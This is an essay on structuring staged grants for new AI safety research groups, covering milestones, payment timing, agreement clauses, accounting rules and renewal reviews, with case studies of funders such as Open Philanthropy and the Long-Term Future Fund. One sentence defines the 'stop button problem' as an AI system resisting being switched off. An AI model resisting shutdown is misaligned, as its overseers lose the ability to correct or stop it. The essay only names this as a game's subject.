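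Grants don't usually pay bonuses, but a funder can promise that a clear negative result won't end anyone's salary early. The group then has several months to write up what it learned and choose a new question. This costs the funder some money if the group has no second idea.

### A milestone sheet for an interpretability group

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model. Suppose two of them have founded a group to build the hidden-goal detector and plan to hire two more.

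The founders should write the first draft of the milestones. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced nuclear energy, argues that milestone funding succeeds when companies set their own milestones, because innovators know best what the key points of progress are. That is also true of research groups, but founders have an incentive to choose milestones they are sure to reach. For each milestone, the funder can ask how many weak groups would also reach it. If most would, the milestone needs a harder check.

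| Month | Weak version | Better version | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hire two researchers | Both founders work full-time and have filled the other posts or can describe a serious search | The funder talks to the founders |
| 3 | Set up the code | Reproduce one published interpretability result on an openly available model | An outside researcher reruns the code |
| 7 | Submit a paper | Write up all results so far, including failures | One outside reader questions the group for an hour |
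| 7 | Show that the detector works | Send in predictions for ten unseen models, with the meaning of each score agreed by month 3 | An outsider prepares the models and keeps the answers |
| 12 | Get an AI company to adopt the detector | Have one outside team try the detector and report what happened | The team writes directly to the funder |
| 12 | Make significant progress | Do research that at least one of two experts thinks worth continuing | The experts read unpublished work and report separately |

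If all six items were binding and a good group had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only 74% of the time. It is better to make only three binding: the founders are working full-time at month 3, the group submits its predictions at month 7, and at least one expert supports the work at month 12. With a 97% chance of meeting each, a good group would meet all three 91% of the time. The other items are there to inform the funder. For instance, a group that can't reproduce a published result by month 3 may have discovered that the result was wrong.

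The sheet also needs a rule for changing direction, because the original plan may be out of date before month 7. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a funder who can pay to abandon a failing approach and start a new one. A funder who can't observe effort may switch too readily to an approach that starts close to completion, and too reluctantly to one that starts far from it. This is because switching is partly a substitute for hard work, which is expensive to motivate, and that advantage disappears if the new approach still needs a lot of hard work. The model assumes that both sides can see how far the project has come, so it applies only loosely here. Still, a safety funder could easily make the same mistakes by approving every small variation on the detector and resisting a switch to a more important question that has to start from nothing.

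The group and the funder could agree that the group may change its question at any time by sending the funder two pages on what it has learned, what it will do instead and which new milestones replace the old ones. The funder would have two weeks to object, and if it didn't reply, the change would stand. Payments would continue in the meantime. A second change in the same year would need the funder's written agreement. If the group changed course after month 5, it would still have to submit its predictions for the ten models, because most of the work on the detector will be finished by then and others can use the result.

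A weak group might use this rule to delay being judged, by moving to a new question whenever the old one is about to be tested. The month 12 review therefore stays on schedule even if the group has changed questions. The experts should allow for a late change, since a good group that switched in month 9 may have only a plan and a few early results. They can still ask why it switched and whether it could have noticed the problem sooner.

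## Setting the payment schedule and writing the agreement

A nonprofit that starts with $600,000 and spends $50,000 a month has nothing left at the end of month 12. If its funder waits until then to begin a review and decides not to renew the grant, the founders can't pay staff through their notice periods or finish a half-written paper. The review has to start much earlier, which limits what the funder can learn from it.

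### How much evidence a payment buys

Suppose a review takes two months and an orderly closure takes three. The founders need to keep $150,000 for the closure, so they need the decision by the end of month 9, and the review has to begin at the end of month 7. A 12-month payment therefore gives the funder about seven months of evidence to review. If hiring takes the first three months, the full team has worked together for only four of them.

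| First payment | Money lasts | Review starts after | Time with a full team by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 6 months | 1 month | None |
| $450,000 | 9 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| $600,000 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| $850,000 | 17 months | 12 months | 9 months |

These figures are slightly too pessimistic. If the nonprofit pays only its founders for the first three months and spends at half the usual rate, it saves $75,000, enough for another six weeks. It also keeps working during the review and can send the funder new results. But the $300,000 payment would not work under any assumptions close to these. The earlier calculation for a six-month first payment assumed that the funder could judge six months of work, but the funder would have to start judging after one month.

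A funder that wants 12 months of evidence could pay $850,000 at the start, but that leaves only $350,000 of the $1.2 million to hold back. With so little held back, even the good review from the earlier calculation gains just $1,000 before costs.

It is usually better to promise an exit grant, a final payment that lets the organization find other funders or close in an orderly way. The funder could pay $600,000, start the review at the end of month 10 and add $150,000 only if it decides to stop. With the same good review, it would stop 46% of the time, so the promise would cost $69,000 on average and reduce staging's gain from $116,000 to $47,000. That is still better than reviewing at month 7 on thin evidence, because staging would lose $56,000 if that review passed only 80% of good organizations and 40% of weak ones.

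A faster review also helps, because a funder that can decide in two weeks instead of two months gains about six weeks of evidence at no extra cost.

Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones can replace one long grant, so the spacing of the milestones matters more than the length of each grant. The first milestone might come one, two or three years after the money, depending on the field. Most seed grants are shorter than three years, but the same reasoning supports one well-timed review over several early ones. If a funder paid every six months and took two months for each review, the organization would spend a third of its time under review.

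### Hiring, leases and computing

A researcher who joins at the start of month 4 has nine months of salary in the bank. But if the funder decides against the nonprofit at the end of month 9, the founders will start closing it down six months after the researcher arrived. With a $300,000 first payment, the funder would decide just as the researcher started. Most good candidates would want to know the result before joining, and the funder would be reviewing two founders without a team.

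Contracts for offices and computing cause similar trouble. A two-year lease at $5,000 a month commits the nonprofit to $120,000, half of which falls due after its first $600,000 has run out. A landlord who notices this may ask the founders to personally guarantee the rent. Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who commit for a year or more. If the nonprofit rents $10,000 of computing a month and could get a 25% discount by committing, renting month to month costs it an extra $30,000 a year.

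Founders can avoid some of this by sharing an office and buying computing as they need it. The funder can also count these commitments as closing costs and agree to cover them if it stops funding the organization. The funder pays nothing for this if the organization passes, and the founders can sign the cheaper contract. Fixed-date tranches on a committed grant cause fewer of these problems, because the founders can show a landlord or job candidate that the full sum has been promised.

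### Does a longer grant change the research?

Some funders hope that longer grants will make researchers bolder. The best direct test is *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), a survey of 4,175 American professors. Each professor imagined receiving a grant whose size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years, were chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, out of five: taking more risk, working faster, moving in a new direction, enlarging current projects, or being more accurate.

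Overall, 36% of professors chose speed, and doubling the length of the grant made them about four percentage points less likely to do so. Doubling the length made no clear difference to risk-taking on average, although tenured professors became more willing to take risks while those without tenure did not. Larger grants made professors more inclined to expand their current projects. All of these effects were small, and changes of the size that funders realistically consider, around 15% to 30%, moved the answers by only one or two percentage points.

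Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. The average professor would accept about $57,000 less, or 7% of the grant, for another year to spend it. In percentage terms, the professors valued extra money three to four times as highly as extra time.

Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it, though they resembled the others in funding and publications. The larger problem is that professors usually keep their jobs when a grant ends, unlike employees of a nonprofit with one funder. Researchers at such a nonprofit are more like the professors without tenure, so a funder shouldn't expect a few more months of guaranteed money to make them bolder. The payment schedule probably matters more because it attracts some people and puts off others, as Myers and Tham also conclude about grant design in general.

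The result on time does suggest letting an organization keep unspent money after the planned end date. This costs the funder nothing extra, and a group that has hired slowly or found a cheaper way to run its experiments then has no reason to rush its spending.

### Paying in advance or in arrears

Everything so far assumes that the funder pays before the organization spends. With payment in arrears, the nonprofit first pays its staff and suppliers, then claims the money back and waits to be reimbursed.

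The UK's Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears if the grantee has submitted its milestone-based report. The standard agreement comes from DSIT, the British science and technology department that includes AISI. The grantee must file its claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. DSIT must first be satisfied that the grantee has already paid for the work in full.

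If the nonprofit spends $50,000 in January, files its claim on 1 February and gets approval the same day, the money arrives in early March. By then it has spent another $50,000, so it needs about $100,000 of its own cash. If it files at the deadline and approval takes two weeks, the money arrives at the end of March and the nonprofit needs about $150,000. The agreement sets no time limit for approval. The nonprofit can't use this cash for anything else while the grant lasts, since each month's payment only replaces money it has already spent.

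A new organization rarely has $100,000 of its own and may not be able to borrow it, because DSIT must consent in writing to any loan connected with the grant. The scheme covers 100% of eligible research costs, but AISI's *Cost Guidance* excludes the costs of setting up a new entity, such as registration, legal fees and a website, and doesn't allow a contingency budget.

AISI's *How to apply* offers "one payment in advance of activity" in exceptional circumstances, decided case by case and written into the agreement. AISI's *Application Guidance* says "one payment" in its timetable but only "payment in advance" later on, so an applicant who needs more than one should ask. A single advance could be enough if the nonprofit received $100,000 at the start and the funder recovered it from the last two claims, since that would cover the gap throughout. The founders would need written permission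 to hold the advance, however, because DSIT can ask for unspent and uncommitted money back at the end of its financial year on 31 March.

Paying grants monthly in arrears is better than paying them when the project is complete. AISI's Challenge Fund, which makes grants of up to £200,000, switched from payment on completion to monthly arrears, which AISI said would ease cash flow for smaller organizations. Under the old arrangement, a team with a £200,000 project would have had to cover the whole sum before being paid.

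Paying in arrears protects a funder well against fraud and unspent money, but it offers little protection against poor research, because a weak group can spend its budget on eligible salaries as easily as a good one. A funder that wants to limit its losses on a seed grant could pay each quarter's budget at the start of the quarter. It would then have at most $150,000 outstanding with this nonprofit, and the founders would need no cash of their own.

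### Clauses that decide what happens

Most terms in a grant agreement matter only when something goes wrong. The table compares DSIT's terms with terms that would suit a new organization with one main funder.

| Question | DSIT's agreement | A possible seed grant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges progress? | DSIT, in its own opinion | A named outsider checks each milestone, and it counts as met unless the funder objects within two weeks |
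| Who can change the plan? | DSIT, by written notice | The grantee, by written notice, unless the funder objects |
| How long to remedy a miss? | A "reasonable opportunity" | 60 days, with payments continuing |
| What does the funder pay after a stop? | No costs of ending employment | Three months' costs |
| What if the funder withdraws? | 30 working days' notice | Three months' notice, then three months' costs |
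| What can the funder reclaim? | All or part of the grant, even for poor progress | Unspent or misused money |

DSIT lists performance measures in an annex but can still decide that progress towards them isn't satisfactory. Its dispute procedure gives the two day-to-day contacts 15 working days to agree before more senior people meet. The procedure doesn't cover disputes about withholding money or ending the grant, which are the ones a grantee would most want to take further.

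The DSIT agreement does not let a grantee change the funded work at all, but it lets the department change the scope of the work, the amount of money and the performance measures. ARIA's *Standard Grant Agreement* lets grantees change their activities with prior written agreement. Either rule would be awkward for a group whose research question may be out of date by month 7. The two-page notice suggested earlier for an interpretability group would give the founders more freedom and still let the funder object.

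The schedule has to allow for any extra time the nonprofit gets to meet a missed milestone. If it gets 60 days and receives no money in the meantime, the review has to start two months earlier, with five months of evidence instead of seven. If the funder keeps paying, the 60 days cost it $100,000. The funder can reduce this cost by offering extra time only for problems that time can solve, such as a late hire or a slow regulator.

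Either side can end the DSIT agreement with 30 working days' notice and without giving a reason. The nonprofit spends about $70,000 in those six weeks, but an orderly closure costs $150,000. An organization could therefore meet every milestone, lose its grant, and be unable to close properly.

ARIA's cancelled competition shows that funders can withdraw for reasons unrelated to the grantee's work. An agreement should treat such a withdrawal separately from a missed milestone. If there is a 10% chance that the funder will withdraw, promising to cover $150,000 in closing costs in that case adds $15,000 to the expected cost of the grant. The promise should be worth much more than that to the founders, who would otherwise face the bill with no income.

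A public department has reasons to set stricter terms. It has to account for taxpayers' money, it may lose its own budget, and it funds many universities, which can absorb a cancelled project. But AISI doesn't negotiate the agreement, so a new organization has to accept these terms or find another funder. Other members of the Alignment Project's funding coalition can use different agreements, and a founder offered a choice should compare the terms as carefully as the grant amounts.

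### A $100,000 video game

In July 2022, EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund granted Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the worry that an AI system pursuing a goal will resist being switched off. Almost two years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) found no mention of the game online except on the fund's own page. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since abandoned it.

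The grant's primary evaluator replied in the comments that such projects are extremely risky and that most early-stage ventures produce very little. The evaluator wouldn't make the grant again, partly because they made it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find.

Another commenter asked whether the fund had paid the grant in stages and whether it could recover the money. One of the fund's managers replied that the fund had not staged this grant, though it had staged others. For a similar grant now, the manager would try to tie payouts to concrete criteria, but wasn't sure this was worth possibly doubling the evaluation time.

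Staging would probably have been worthwhile for a game. Suppose the fund had paid $40,000 for a playable prototype and held back $60,000. If 80% of projects like this fail and a prototype exposes nine in ten of those failures, the fund would have saved about $43,000 on average, ignoring any good game it stopped by mistake. If doubling the evaluation had added 20 hours, staging would have been worthwhile unless an hour of the grantmaker's time was worth more than about $2,000. That is a high value, though perhaps not an absurd one in the summer of 2022, when the fund had plenty of money. A game is also an unusually easy case because anyone can tell whether a prototype runs, and few research groups could offer such a clear test for the second payment.

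The manager said the fund's agreements often let it claw back money for unsatisfactory progress, but was nervous about using that right unless both sides had agreed in advance what satisfactory progress meant. Recovering money that a grantee had spent on something other than the grant's purpose was much easier to justify.

The commenter suggested a test between the two. If a grantee produces nothing, the funder could ask whether it at least did a fair amount of work, perhaps 40% to 50% of a full-time year for a grant like this one. The manager thought this made sense and believed the company had worked the hours it promised. The fund therefore had no claim to the money under that test, even though it had received no game.

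The test is sensible because clawback for poor results is harsh and impractical. By the end of month 7, the $50,000-a-month nonprofit has spent $350,000 of its first $600,000, mostly on salaries. DSIT's terms would let a funder demand the whole $600,000 within 30 days, which would make the nonprofit insolvent. The threat of such a demand also discourages founders from reporting bad news. When a project was going badly, the fund's grantees often volunteered to return money or use it differently. They would be less likely to do so if the funder could then demand a larger sum.

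The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. Its managers wanted to do other work, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* also mentions that some of the grants that most excited them, including grants to individuals and companies, were legally complex and took disproportionate time. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates its successor's launch to August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, these legally complex grants remain within the new fund's scope, and EA Funds is working on making them easier.

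### American accounting and tax rules

In the United States, a milestone can also change how a nonprofit accounts for a grant. Under rules that the Financial Accounting Standards Board revised in 2018, a grant is conditional if the agreement contains both a barrier the grantee has to overcome and a right for the funder to take back or withhold money. Hiring two researchers or releasing a set of tests can be a barrier, but submitting a routine annual report isn't.

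A nonprofit can't record a conditional grant as income until it meets the condition. If the funder pays before then, the nonprofit records the money as a liability, roughly like a deposit. The nonprofit records an unconditional promise as income immediately, even if the cash comes later.

Suppose the $1.2 million nonprofit has an unconditional promise paid in tranches on fixed dates. Ignoring a small discount for later payments, it reports $1.2 million of income and $600,000 of spending in its first year, then no income and a $600,000 loss in its second. A landlord or new donor who looks only at the second year may wrongly think the nonprofit is in trouble. If half the money instead depends on a milestone that the nonprofit meets early in the second year, it reports $600,000 of income in each year and breaks even. Because the conditional grant produces smoother accounts even though the money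 is less certain, a careful reader should check the notes on promised grants as well as the totals.

Tax law adds duties if the funder is a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company. A foundation can give to a public charity with few formalities, but a new nonprofit may wait months for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to recognize it as a public charity. Until then, the foundation must exercise what the law calls expenditure responsibility, as it must for grants to companies.

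The foundation first has to look into the grantee's management and track record. It then needs a signed agreement in which the grantee promises to use the money only for the stated purpose, repay anything it spends on other purposes, keep records and report every year. The foundation also reports the grant to the IRS. If the grantee doesn't send its report, the foundation has to withhold further payments until it does. A foundation that neglects these duties can owe a tax of 20% of the grant.

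These duties concern how the grantee spends the money, not whether its research succeeds. A foundation can therefore meet them even if it pays the whole grant at once, and it doesn't have to reclaim money when an experiment fails. Staging makes one of the duties easier to meet, because a foundation can withhold a payment only if it hasn't already paid the full grant.

Many new organizations avoid the problem by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the grant and runs the project under its own legal status. Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, which on $600,000 is $30,000 to $60,000, enough to fund about a month of the nonprofit's work. A funder could reduce the fee by sending the first $150,000 through a sponsor and the other $450,000 directly once the IRS has recognized the nonprofit. At 7%, the fee would fall from $42,000 to $10,500. The agreement should let the sponsor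 receive the rest if recognition comes late, so that the delay doesn't leave the founders without salaries.

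## Running check-ins and the renewal review

By default, Coefficient Giving does not ask grantees for formal written reports. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the grantmaker who investigated a grant usually gets in touch about every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress, problems and questions left open by the first investigation. Some grants, especially small ones, have no check-ins at all. If a grant is eligible for renewal, the grantmaker investigates it again as it nears its end.

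A 12-month seed grant would therefore get one check-in, or perhaps two, before the funder has to decide whether to renew it. The law or a funding partner sometimes also requires a brief report, typically for grants to individuals, companies and foreign organizations without US tax-exempt status. Many new organizations fall into these groups, so a two-person startup may have more paperwork than a large charity.

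### What a check-in is for

Hiring problems show up early in a new group, so a first call at month 3 is worth the time, with another at month 7. Half an hour is usually enough. The grantmaker can ask what has changed since the last call, what the group has given up on, who has joined or left, and how many months its money will last.

The grantmaker should also ask what help the founders need. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers described helping grantees make key hires, advising them on strategy and introducing them to useful people. An introduction that lets a five-person nonprofit hire someone two months sooner may help it more than anything the funder learns from the call.

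Founders can stay quiet about problems if admitting them would even slightly lower their chance of renewal. If admitting in month 7 that the main experiment isn't working lowers the chance of a $600,000 renewal from 90% to 80%, the admission costs them $60,000 on average, which may be more than the grantmaker's help is worth.

A funder can reduce this problem by keeping check-ins separate from the payment decision. The agreement can limit the renewal review to what the founders submit and what outside reviewers think of it, and exclude notes from check-ins unless the founders agree. It should make exceptions for misused money, the loss of a founder and serious risks of harm. A large funder can also give the review to a staff member who didn't run the check-ins, though that person might need an extra ten hours to get to know the group.

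Check-ins can never be fully separated from the renewal review, because a grantmaker who does both will remember a worrying call. If a problem might threaten the renewal, the honest course is to tell the founders during the call, since they can do much more about it in month 7 than in month 11.

### Starting early enough

An investigation at Coefficient Giving typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Approval often takes another week or two. In 2024, the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 days for foreign ones. For an American nonprofit, the whole process adds up to between two and four months. Renewals can be faster, but complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months to investigate.

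If a nonprofit's money runs out at the end of month 12, a slow but ordinary investigation has to start before the end of month 8. The schedule suggested earlier, with a review from the end of month 10 and a promised exit grant, works only for a funder at the fast end of this range. The funder should also tell founders about the conditional approval on the day it happens. Over 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage at Coefficient Giving are eventually paid, so it is usually safe for founders to offer someone a job at that point.

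Funders often make renewal decisions late because they want to see as many results as possible first. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *what if philanthropy hoarded uncertainty not money* (2026) complains that these decisions can take many months and reach nonprofits only weeks before their grants end. Waiting makes the funder a little more certain, but the nonprofit has to plan for both renewal and rejection in the meantime.

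Renewals can be quick if the funder expects to say yes. Grant Witness' *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health handles about 50,000 renewals a year based on progress reports, and that in the 2023 fiscal year it kept only 912 projects (less than 2%) waiting more than 60 days. But the number of projects delayed that long nearly tripled last year, so even routine renewals depend on the agency working normally.

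### Gathering the evidence

The founders should start by writing about five pages that compare the year's work with the milestones, including what failed. These pages should also set out a plan and budget for the next year. The founders can attach the two or three pieces of work they think best. They can also name people who have used the work, and someone who thinks the group is on the wrong track.

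The grantmaker then has to check this independently, and a search for published work isn't enough. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what became of 28 grants from two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after they were made. Sempere left out five because of possible conflicts of interest and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for the other 23.

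| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants did as well as expected or better. Sempere couldn't judge six others, which had received more than a third of the money, so the true number could be as high as 17. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some of the grants, found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

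A funder that renewed grants on the basis of such a search would therefore risk ending grants that deserved renewal. A single email to the grantee can change the assessment considerably. Sempere wrote to the organizer of a community centre in Moscow, who replied that the $50,000 grant had kept it running until 2020, when it became financially independent. Even plentiful data may not settle the most important question. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, averaged about 20,000 views per video before a $39,000 grant and 107,000 afterwards, but Sempere couldn't tell whether any of the viewers had become researchers or donors.

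Most of these grants were small and speculative, and the ratings are one person's judgement, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often new organizations succeed. But Sempere noticed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did much better than the others. This finding is useful at renewal, when every grantee has at least a year of such experience to show.

### Whom to consult

For a $600,000 renewal, the grantmaker might talk to two technical experts, someone who has used the group's work, another funder and an employee who isn't a founder. The experts need careful questions, and there is a good set in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which comes from its review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

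Open Philanthropy asked outside academics whether the work was new, sound and clearly written. It also asked them how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, in concrete terms such as how long a graduate student in their department would need. It asked its own technical advisors whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI, whether another approach would suit the problem better, and how the work was most likely to turn out relevant or irrelevant.

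Reviewers left several questions blank, and one wrote that they couldn't judge how hard the results had been to get. A funder should encourage reviewers to say when they can't judge something, because an expert's guess about an unfamiliar subject is easy to mistake for evidence. One advisor listed the ways a paper might be relevant to safety after all, and the first was that the advisor had misunderstood it.

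### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

This review was part of the best documented renewal in AI safety. MIRI was not a new organization, since it dates from 2000 and had been doing technical research full-time since 2013. In 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year and had more than a year's money in reserve, so a refusal would have slowed its growth but not forced it to close.

MIRI's main research agenda, "agent foundations", was to find a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. One research problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. Few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to judge the work.

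Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five notable papers or results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent four papers and one confidential result. Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisors read each paper and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Because the fifth result was still confidential, only the advisor Paul Christiano and the program officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

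Before seeing any reviews, the grant's investigator, Nick Beckstead, asked MIRI to predict them and to say which results would be informative. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, published the answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He correctly expected mostly lukewarm reviews, but was less successful at predicting which paper would do best. He gave only a 10% chance of a "good" outside review to the paper that most impressed the reviewers, which was about a computer system that can reason about its own proofs.

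Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund. It compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could not learn much about MIRI's progress from the reviews, but it saw no compelling alternative.

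Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It would have given $1.5 million a year for two years if it had wanted to help MIRI grow as fast as possible. It thought one could argue for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year. Its reasons for giving something included the chance that its advisors were wrong, MIRI's early work drawing attention to AI risk, and the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said that two of the least liked papers had led directly to a more important result, logical induction.

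Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. By then it would probably need to see a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" that the research mattered, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

One critic thought the verdict was so damaging that they bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that the funder's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. The loser would donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman, who won, chose MIRI.

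Open Philanthropy made its next decision in October 2017, sooner than planned. Its notice, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, announced $3.75 million over three years, raising its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a more robust case that the work might be extremely valuable.

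MIRI (2019) shows that this grant came in yearly payments of $1.25 million. A second notice, titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, reports that Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave another $7.7 million. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The later grants are weak evidence that the 2017 decision was right, because the funder didn't cite new results to justify them.

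### When reviewers disagree

Much of the disagreement about MIRI came from reviewers answering different questions. For the paper on self-reasoning systems, the outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisors doubted that the paper addressed a real problem for practical AI systems. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, while the other thought it less promising than usual. The work could easily have been difficult, well done and irrelevant, and an average score would have hidden that.

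Reviewing papers one at a time also obscured the connection between two of them. Soares counted the two as a single result because the interesting discovery was that the kinds of reasoning they described were hard to combine. Logical induction came from the attempt to combine them. One advisor noticed the conflict and could imagine it leading somewhere, but wasn't excited by the paper itself. At a renewal review, at least one expert should read all of a group's main work and ask how it fits together.

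It is harder to know how much weight to give one enthusiastic reviewer, because that depends on how many reviewers the funder asked. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of being very enthusiastic about a good group and a 5% chance of being very enthusiastic about a weak one, and the funder starts out 40% confident that a group is good. If it asks one reviewer, who is very enthusiastic, its confidence should rise to 73%. If it asks 12 and exactly one is very enthusiastic, its confidence should fall to 29%, because a good group would usually get more than one very enthusiastic review out of 12.

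MIRI's case was stronger than that, because the enthusiastic reviewer saw newer work than most of the earlier reviewers had, and the funder rated this person's judgement especially highly. Even 29% may be enough to continue funding, since in the example of the $1.2 million nonprofit, the funder should stop only if the chance that the organization is good falls below 15%. For the same reason, Dewey could estimate in 2017 that MIRI's agenda had about a 10% chance of being very helpful and still want to fund some of it.

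The conditions that Open Philanthropy set in 2016 essentially required MIRI to make a convincing argument. This kind of milestone lets a group succeed in a way nobody predicted, which suits research whose direction may change. But it leaves open whom the group has to convince, and it favours groups that are good at explaining themselves. MIRI learned only in 2017 what sort of reviewer would change the funder's mind. The funder could have described that person in 2016 and promised to find one or two such people itself, so that MIRI couldn't pick a friendly one.

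For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy used a committee of staff and outside advisors to set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that members read the organizations' material, met to discuss it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. The funder then averaged their votes, so an organization that only a minority supports still gets some money.

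Averaging is riskier for a new organization than for MIRI, which had reserves and other donors and so could use a partial grant. If two of five committee members vote to give a new organization $600,000 and three vote to give it nothing, it gets $240,000, enough for less than five months. A five-person nonprofit with one funder might be better off if the committee first decided whether to renew, then averaged only the amount.

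### Six possible decisions

The table shows what each decision might mean for the nonprofit that spends $50,000 a month.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up | The work is strong and the group can use more money well | $1 million or more for the next year |
| Renew | The group is likely enough to be good and its plan still makes sense | $600,000 |
| Extend briefly | A particular result is due soon and could change the decision | $100,000 for two months |
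| Redirect | The team is good but its question no longer matters | $600,000 for a new plan |
| Exit grant | The funder is leaving but the group needs time to close or find other money | $150,000 to $300,000 |
| Stop | The group has misused money, or has enough left to close properly | Nothing |

A brief extension can be very good value. Suppose that after the review, the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the group is good, and renewing now would be worth $200,000 on average, net of its cost. If an experiment will finish within two months, and good groups pass it 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, the funder can pay $100,000 now and the other $500,000 only after a pass. This raises the average net value to $410,000. But an extension without a particular result to wait for just postpones the decision, and the best employees may leave in the meantime.

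Open Philanthropy has made several exit grants in or near AI safety. *Center for AI Safety*, a notice from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, records $1.87 million in October 2023, enough to run the center for about a year. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records $423,500 for that think tank in July 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave FABRIC $582,000 for about a year.

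A year of exit funding is generous, but it would defeat the purpose of staging a seed grant, because the $50,000-a-month nonprofit would receive $600,000, exactly what the funder was trying to save. Three months is enough to close in an orderly way but hardly enough to find a new funder, given how long a grant investigation can take.

Six months may be a reasonable compromise. With the good review, the three extra months would cost the funder another $69,000 on average. If the extra time lets half of the good organizations it stops funding find other money instead of closing, the funder gains about $68,000 from avoiding those false stops, which roughly covers that cost. It should offer six months when other funders are likely to be interested, and three when they aren't. If the founders agree, it can also tell other funders why it is leaving, since a reason such as "we no longer fund this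 area" is much less damaging than silence.

### Too few people to review grants

Check-ins and renewal reviews take time that funders may not have. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* for Coefficient Giving in May 2026, said in the comments that an organization can be doing well and still lack money because it is waiting in a queue. Coefficient Giving may not have the staff to investigate a renewal or expansion soon. It also can't reassess every grantee that says it could use more money every few months.

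The blogger Scott Alexander had asked why this should be so difficult. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to support many of the fund's grantees. But it had information that made it pessimistic about some others, and grantmakers with more time and context might have decided differently in those cases.

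Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If organizations have ten people each, that is about three organizations per grantmaker, which sounds manageable. Abramovitch also thought that renewing well-known groups should mostly mean reading and approving their plans. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker mentioned earlier agreed that some renewals go very quickly, but said that others are a chance to improve a grantee's plans. The grantmaker also thought the ratio was misleading because much of the job is bringing new people into the field, but Abramovitch was not convinced.

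Hiring may not shorten the queue much. Muehlhauser expected the new hires on one team to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders for new organizations. Each new organization will need its own renewal decision a year or two later. Coefficient Giving told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500 applications, but Muehlhauser said that managers' time was scarce and the bar for hiring was high. Peter Slattery suggested letting more people begin with very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who did well.

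A commenter, Buhl, asked whether Coefficient Giving should instead investigate less rigorously. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, thought AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Doing so could save a lot of time on renewals. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year for renewals and a full review takes 40 hours. They can review 25 grantees. If two-thirds of grantees need only a five-hour check, they can handle 60.

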